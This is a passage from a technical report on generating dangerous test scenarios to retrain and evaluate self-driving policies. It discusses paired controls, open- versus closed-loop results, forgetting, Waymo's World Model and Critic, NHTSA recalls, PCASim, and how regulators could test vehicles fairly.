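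This probably doesn't account for most of ChatScene's improvement. An overall score combining ten measures, including route completion, rose from 0.632 to 0.905, and the same selection rule applied to the other generators. But the 4.3% crash rate is from the best version found during training, and longer training would have made the policy less useful.

Paired controls are meant to prevent this. In the training data of Luo and colleagues, a rule-based expert slows down before the parked vehicle in both copies of a scene, then stops for the pedestrian in one and drives on in the other. The two copies look the same until the pedestrian appears, so the policy can learn when to stop only from the pedestrian. These controls make up about 30% of the generated training samples.

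When the researchers left them out, the main score improved sharply and the driving got worse:

| Measure | With paired controls | Without paired controls |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that avoid the pedestrian | 75.1% | 94.4% |
| Progress when there is no pedestrian | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Needless braking when there is no pedestrian | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Scenes with extra braking once the pedestrian appears | 16.5% | 3.5% |

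Source: Luo and colleagues.

The policy had learned to stop near parked vehicles whether or not anyone stepped out. In every generated scene with an inserted vehicle, a pedestrian had stepped out, so stopping was always safe.

Needless braking rose only to 5.0%, which is surprisingly low for a policy that covered less than a quarter of the expected distance. This is probably because the measure covers only the first half second of each plan, while progress covers the whole plan. A plan that starts at normal speed and then stops doesn't count as needless braking. The researchers' limit for accepting a model was 10%, so the policy would probably have passed if this had been the only check.

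The collision-free rate was misleading in other cases too. It rose from 75.1% to 80.4% when Luo and colleagues stopped discarding faulty scenes, such as those where the pedestrian was too small to recognise or appeared at the wrong time. But the policy then braked less often for the pedestrian and made less progress when there was none. Conversely, the LAW policy's collision-free rate fell from 96.7% to 79.1% after retraining, but the policy drove much better, as its progress in the control scenes rose from 11.3% to 87.2%.

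Even with paired controls, the policies mostly learned to be careful near parked vehicles. Over five rounds, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 39.0% to 76.5%. The share of checks in which it planned to slow down in advance rose from 29.7% to 63.1%, but the share of scenes in which it braked more once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 4.5% to 18.5%. AutoVLA, another vision-language-action policy, showed the same pattern. Slowing down early is sensible, and the expert also did it, but a policy that relies on it remains weak when a pedestrian appears somewhere unexpected.

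Do and colleagues report no paired controls for SPHINX. In their wrong-way driver example, the retrained car has already released the throttle and is braking at 0.37 in the first printed frame, while the other vehicle is still distant. This may be well-timed caution, or the retrained policy may approach every intersection this way. Testing it on a copy of the scene without the wrong-way driver would distinguish between the two. A run counts as a success only if the car finishes the scenario, so the policy can't succeed by parking, but the success rate doesn't penalise needless braking.

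Training on stronger attacks can also make the policy more cautious. Mei and colleagues found that training with two attackers instead of one lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic from 13.3% to 8.8%, but lowered route completion from 78.6% to 75.4%. They suggest the added pressure made the policy more conservative.

### Safer plans can lead to more crashes

AutoVLA's collision-free rate more than doubled during open-loop training, from 26.1% to 57.9%. When Luo and colleagues then let it drive in a closed loop, it hit the pedestrian about twice as often as before:

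| Policy | Outcome | Before retraining | After open-loop training | After further closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Hits pedestrian | 35.6% | 74.9% | 12.3% |
| AutoVLA | Passes safely | 59.5% | 22.7% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Hits pedestrian | 43.6% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| ReCogDrive | Passes safely | 15.3% | 42.9% | 85.9% |
| LAW | Hits pedestrian | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| LAW | Passes safely | 0% | 22.7% | 42.3% |

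Source: Luo and colleagues, from 163 test scenes.

The researchers conclude that better plans don't necessarily lead to better driving, but they don't identify why this happened with AutoVLA. The policy may have kept postponing its braking. The simulator carries out only the first half second of each plan before the policy produces a new one. If every plan held a speed of 8 metres per second for half a second and then slowed to 4, each plan would look safe, but the car would never reach the part where it slows down.

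Another possibility is that the car reached situations missing from its training. Open-loop training covers only situations the expert encountered. The expert always approached the parked vehicle at a safe speed, so the policy has no example of how to recover when it arrives a little too fast.

Closed-loop training addresses both problems. The policy drives in the simulator and makes its own mistakes, and at each point it learns to copy the plan the expert would follow from there. Two rounds of this training cut AutoVLA's collision rate from 74.9% to 12.3%, well below where it had started.

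This affects how far to trust other retraining results. CorrectAD's measure of failure is also open-loop, so an improvement on it could disappear, or even reverse, once the policy drives the car. The controlled test of the failure map is weaker evidence for the same reason, since it used open-loop scores throughout. ReCogDrive improved in both kinds of test, but nobody has checked whether the six-point advantage of feedback holds in a closed loop.

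### Forgetting

A policy that trains only on rare dangers can lose its ordinary skills. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing examples of normal driving into the new training data. Luo and colleagues measured its effect on ReCogDrive by varying the share of normal driving over four rounds:

| Share of normal driving in training | Collision-free rate | Change in error on normal driving |
|---|---|---|
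| 0% | 79.6% | +41.3% |
| 50% | 76.7% | +4.3% |
| 67% | 74.4% | +4.6% |
| 80% | 75.1% | +5.4% |

Source: Luo and colleagues.

Without replay, the policy did slightly better with pedestrians and much worse at everything else. Replaying normal driving for half of the training prevented most of that decline but made the policy about three points worse with pedestrians. Larger shares of replay did not help further, although the researchers used 80% in their main pedestrian experiments.

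Another experiment tested whether a policy could learn to stop at stop signs without getting worse at avoiding pedestrians. The training data for stop signs included the earlier pedestrian scenes. AutoVLA's collision-free rate with pedestrians fell only from 57.9% to 56.9%, and ReCogDrive's from 76.5% to 73.3%.

However, these policies had more difficulty learning the new skill. AutoVLA stopped correctly before the line in 59.9% of cases, compared with 89.7% when it learned about stop signs without the earlier pedestrian training. For ReCogDrive, the figures were 35.8% and 66.7%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test contained only ten independent approaches to stop-controlled intersections, but the gap was large for both policies. Retraining on one weakness after another may therefore become slower with each added weakness.

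Another safeguard is to reject a newly trained model unless it beats the current one on a fixed set of development scenes. This rule prevented the five-point drop in the fourth round. It doesn't catch declines that the development scenes don't measure, so Luo and colleagues also reject any model whose error on normal driving rises by more than 10%.

That planning error is an open-loop measure, and a low value is weak evidence that a policy still drives well. After open-loop training, AutoVLA's planning error on normal driving was 13.2% lower than at the start, but its collision rate in closed-loop pedestrian scenes had doubled.

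CurricuVLM reduces the risk of forgetting by introducing danger gradually. The probability that the next training scene is a dangerous one rises with the number of training steps:

p = min(κ × t / T × p_max, p_max)

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, p_max is the highest probability, and κ sets how quickly the probability reaches p_max. If κ is 2, it reaches p_max halfway through training. The policy therefore learns ordinary driving first and continues to train on it afterwards.

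Policies trained with CurricuVLM and with LLM-Attacker crashed less in ordinary traffic than policies trained on ordinary traffic alone. Training on a mixture of dangerous and ordinary scenes can therefore improve normal driving. SPHINX also adds its scenes to the original training data, but Do and colleagues report results only for the five dangerous situations, so we can't tell whether their policies got worse in ordinary traffic.

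### A trial on a real vehicle

Luo and colleagues tested ReCogDrive on a full-size electric van in an empty parking lot. They pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle and let the policy control the van's speed. A passage counted as safe if the safety driver didn't have to brake to prevent a collision. The policy received no additional training on real driving.

| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages | Median speed when the dummy appeared | Median time left before the crossing point |
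|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s | 1.9 s |
| After open-loop training | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s | 3.6 s |
| After further closed-loop training | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s | 1.9 s |

Source: Luo and colleagues.

Five trials per version provide little evidence. If retraining made no difference, chance alone would split the five safe runs, out of the ten before and after open-loop training, at least this favourably to the retrained version about 10% of the time. The gap between the two retrained versions is even weaker evidence, since chance would produce one that large about 26% of the time. The number of safe runs also depends on when the safety driver decided to brake.

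The speeds are more informative because they show how the policy's behaviour changed. After open-loop training, the van approached the parked vehicle more slowly and had almost twice as long to react. It also slowed by 1.71 metres per second after the dummy appeared, compared with 0.96 before retraining. No version brought the van to a complete stop. In the control runs without a dummy, the van's lowest speed was slightly higher after retraining, so it hadn't simply become slow everywhere.

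Other policies transferred less well. Luo and colleagues showed AutoVLA the camera images from test runs driven by the rule-based expert. Open-loop training raised its collision-free rate on these images from 55.9% to 74.0%, but its progress in the runs without a dummy fell from 96.9% to 62.9%. The same training had increased its progress in simulation, so the caution that paired controls had limited there returned on real images.

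The two retrained versions of ReCogDrive also changed order between simulation and the real van. In simulation, the version with closed-loop training passed safely in 85.9% of scenes and the open-loop version in 42.9%, but on the van the open-loop version did better. With so few real trials, the reversal may be chance, though the researchers offer a plausible explanation. Their closed-loop simulator carries out only the first point of each plan, half a second ahead, so training there may improve that point but not the rest. On the van, the policy took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan. By then the first point was out of date, and the van presumably had to follow the later, less reliable part of the plan.

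## How can the two approaches be combined?

A large model can propose situations that a policy has never encountered, and the policy's failures show which situations need the most work. Some generators, such as KG-ASG, use both kinds of information to build a single scene. A developer can also combine the two sources by deciding how many scenes each should supply. Waymo has described a tool of each kind but has published little about how they work together.

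### Waymo's World Model and Critic

The World Model, announced in February 2026, supplies the general knowledge. Waymo trained Genie 3, the video model behind it, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can specify the weather or a whole scene in words, or rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users. They can also change how the ego vehicle drove in a recording, for example to check whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

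Some of these simulations are only partly prior-driven. In one demonstration, Waymo's car evades a wrong-way driver. The simulation follows a real event, then switches to generated camera and lidar images.

The Critic supplies the failure evidence. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes it as an AI system that reviews driving and flags problems. Waymo then corrects a problem in four steps:

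1. The Critic flags poor driving by the driverless fleet.
2. Waymo generates better ways of driving in the same event and trains the policy on them.
3. The new policy drives in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked.
4. Waymo releases the policy once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

The second step changes how the car behaves in the event, but not the event itself. A failure-driven generator would also vary the scene, and the World Model could presumably do this. Waymo doesn't say whether it uses the World Model this way.

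According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and tens of billions more in simulation. It checks for danger, illegal manoeuvres and uncomfortable braking, so it can catch faults that a collision score would miss.

Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the policy risks "grading its own homework". But in the December account, the policy, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model. If that model has trouble recognising an unusual lane closure, the Critic may overlook the same mistakes as the policy. The risk may be small, since Waymo adapts the model separately for each task and the Critic can review an event after it has ended. Waymo could measure the risk by counting the faults that police or passengers reported but the Critic missed.

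Waymo gives no such figure in its three accounts. It also doesn't report how many World Model scenes it uses, how realistic they are by any measure, or how much they improve the policy.

Waymo makes a case for using both sources. In December it argued that no amount of simulation can replace the experience of driverless cars on real roads, and in August that nobody can find every edge case by driving on the road. These claims are compatible because road driving reveals faults that nobody thought to test for, while simulation covers events too rare to wait for.

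### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy uses weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars drive.

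In February, Waymo had shown a World Model scene of a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Being able to simulate a hazard therefore doesn't show that the policy can handle it. It's unclear from the demonstration whether Waymo tested or trained its policy on floods, and a cul-de-sac is very different from a 40 mph road. In this case the car had detected the water, so scenes in which it had to stop would probably have helped more than scenes that only varied the water's appearance.

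Closed freeway lanes were a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events: six in Phoenix in April, when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into closed lanes. The report attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, and by 29 June all of its driverless cars had new software that addressed both causes.

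The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. The last three came days after another software update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November. Waymo later stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent fix.

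The hazard was probably easy to think of, because any list of dangerous situations would include roadworks. Waymo also had plenty of failure evidence by June. But it needed a fix that also worked at closures its cars hadn't yet encountered. One way to check this is to test the new software on closures that the developers haven't used in training, with different signs, cone layouts and traffic. NHTSA's report on the recall doesn't describe how Waymo tested its fix.

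The June update may have made the incidents rarer per mile even though they recurred, but neither the recall report nor the press reports give the freeway mileage needed to check. The counts are also hard to interpret because every car runs similar software, so a single confusing closure can cause incidents for several cars on the same day.

These incidents also show why the choice of loss matters. A search that rewards only collisions would have given all eleven autumn incidents a score of zero. Waymo's crash record doesn't reveal the fault either. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true even if the cars still handle closed lanes badly.

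*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued another recall at the same time, over intersections where a person directs traffic. Here the two approaches could complement each other well, because the failure identifies the family of scenarios and general knowledge can supply variants. Hogan suggests several in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, such as a car that loses sight of the officer, or a person who isn't a police officer waving the car through a red light.

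### PCASim, a research hybrid

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCASim*, combine a language model with adversarial training in a loop:

1. A program picks out risky encounters from recordings of city intersections and adds dangerous behaviour, such as another car following half a metre behind.
2. Given a user's request, a language model retrieves similar scenes and writes a new one, which the system turns into simulator code.
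3. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking vehicle in the scene.
4. The attacker stops learning, and the ego vehicle trains against it.
5. Encounters that the ego vehicle avoids go back into the library of scenes.

The loop uses general knowledge mainly at step 2 and outcome feedback at steps 3 and 4. Step 5 is unusual because it saves the encounters the policy handles successfully. The advantage is that in every saved encounter, a crash has been shown to be avoidable. But the loop doesn't use the encounters that still end in a crash to choose the next scenes, even though they are the best evidence of where the policy is weak.

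| Ego vehicle's manoeuvre | Crash rate before training | Crash rate after training | Timeouts before | Timeouts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 72.7% | 46.1% | 3 | 7 |
| Changing lanes | 57.1% | 24.2% | 3 | 6 |
| Going straight | 73.3% | 46.6% | 4 | 8 |
| Turning | 80.0% | 42.8% | 2 | 8 |

Source: Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

The average crash rate fell from 70.8% to 39.9%, so the "30%" improvement in the abstract is a drop of about 31 percentage points. An earlier method, tested with the same simulator and data, ended at 42.2%, only about two points higher. However, that method's attackers caused fewer crashes to begin with (62.8%), so PCASim's ego vehicle may have faced a harder test.

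The total number of timeouts rose from 12 to 29, although the researchers describe it as stable. Some increase is expected, since a run that no longer ends in a crash can last until the time limit. The ego vehicle may also have learned to wait, but the paper has no paired controls that would show whether it did.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to the safer driving, because no experiment compares retraining on its scenes with retraining on the recorded encounters alone. Adding checks and a vote among several answers raised the model's average score for scene writing from 64.8 to 80.2, but on only six test scenes. The simulator is simple, with no camera or lidar data, and the results include no figures for computing time or money.

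### A combined procedure for 1,000 scenes

The following procedure uses general knowledge to choose the first tests and the failures found to choose the next ones. The numbers are invented.

1. **Seal the final test (200 scenes).** People outside the development team prepare 100 hazardous scenes and a paired control for each. Some of the hazards come from sources that the generator doesn't use, so that the test doesn't share all of its blind spots.
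2. **List the families.** A language model proposes 40 scenario families, with crash records and local traffic rules as reference texts.
3. **Make a first pass (320 scenes).** The policy drives eight scenes from each family, with varied speeds and gaps. The tester records illegal manoeuvres and needless stops as well as collisions.
4. **Follow the failures (360 scenes).** Each family in which the policy failed gets more scenes in proportion to its failure rate, much like the quota rule in the failure map. A diagnosis suggests what to vary, a search sets the exact values, and an escape check removes unavoidable crashes.
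5. **Keep exploring (120 scenes).** Seven families that the policy passed, but with the closest near misses, get ten more scenes each. Ten new families get five scenes each.
6. **Retrain and run the sealed test.** The developer retrains the policy on the scenes from steps 3 to 5, mixed with ordinary driving, and compares the old and new versions on the sealed scenes.

Suppose the policy fails in five of the 40 families during the first pass. Step 4 then divides its 360 scenes like this:

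| Family | Failures in eight scenes | Additional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lane | 5 | 150 |
| Wrong-way driver | 3 | 90 |
| Flooded road | 2 | 60 |
| Pedestrian behind a parked van | 1 | 30 |
| Officer directing traffic | 1 | 30 |

Eight scenes give only a rough estimate of a family's failure rate. If the true rate is 30%, the policy will fail in none or only one of the eight about a quarter of the time. The tester should therefore recalculate the quotas after the first 180 scenes.

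Rarer faults are harder to catch. If the policy fails in 5% of a family's scenes, the first pass has only a 34% chance of producing a failure. Ten more scenes raise that to 60%, so near misses are useful for choosing which families to test again.

The exploratory share has to be fixed in advance because exploration will nearly always look less productive than targeted testing. If 40% of the 360 targeted scenes and 5% of the 120 exploratory scenes end in failure, the targeted scenes produce 144 failures and the exploratory scenes only six. A tester who moved scenes to wherever failures were most common would soon stop exploring. But only the exploratory failures can include a new family, as in the earlier example with 120 scenes.

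The sealed test also has limits. With 100 hazardous scenes, a drop from 30 failures to 15 is probably a real improvement, but a drop from 30 to 25 could easily be due to chance. If the developer uses the test to choose among many versions of the policy, the best score will be partly due to luck, so the test needs new scenes from time to time.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure but not the whole. The split between targeted and exploratory scenes is a matter of judgement. A developer might use a larger share of exploratory scenes to test a new policy than to fix a known fault before a release.

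Computing time depends heavily on the search method. The first pass would take about 8 GPU-hours at ScenGE's reported rate. The 360 targeted scenes would take just over an hour at KG-ASG's average speed, but 36 to 42 hours at STRIVE's speed with ten vehicles per scene. These figures exclude retraining and the time people spend checking scenes, and detailed camera and lidar simulation would presumably take more computing time.

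### What regulators and outside testers can use

A developer can use every step of this procedure, but a regulator who sees only the car's behaviour has to rely on the manufacturer to explain a failure. Outsiders cannot tell from the June recall how many of the May events came from poor recognition and how many from wrong priorities, because the recall joins the two causes with "and/or".

Regulators can still set requirements for behaviour. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo has to prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before they can return to California's freeways. An outside tester could check these broad groups of scenarios without access to the software's internals.

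Comparing vehicles requires testing them all on the same set, and a set built from one vehicle's failures would be unfair to that vehicle. Suppose vehicles A and B each fail in 10 of 100 scenario families, with four in common. On a test built from A's failures, A fails in all ten families and B in four, although they are equally good overall.

Pooling the failures of vehicles A and B gives 16 families, and each vehicle fails in ten of them. But a third vehicle, C, might also fail in ten families, only four of which are in the pool. It would look much better than A and B simply because nobody had searched for its faults. To keep the test fair, the tester would have to search equally hard for every vehicle's faults and rebuild the set whenever a vehicle was added.

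General knowledge and crash records are therefore better starting points for a common test. Such a test can still favour a vehicle whose faults it does not cover. The tester can reduce this risk by drawing on several sources and by adding scenario families as new kinds of failure appear on the road.

Another problem with a fixed public test is that developers can train on its exact scenes. Their vehicles may then pass a cut-in at 12 metres but fail one at 10. To prevent this, a regulator can publish the families and the ranges of speeds and gaps but keep the exact values secret, so that developers can prepare only by improving across the whole range. Scenic programs suit this purpose because they specify ranges of values. Every vehicle in a comparison has to drive the same secret scenes, because a new draw may be easier or harder.

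An outside tester can also run a separate search against each vehicle, using only outcomes such as collisions, near misses and illegal manoeuvres. The tester can report the faults to that vehicle's developer and leave them out of the comparison.
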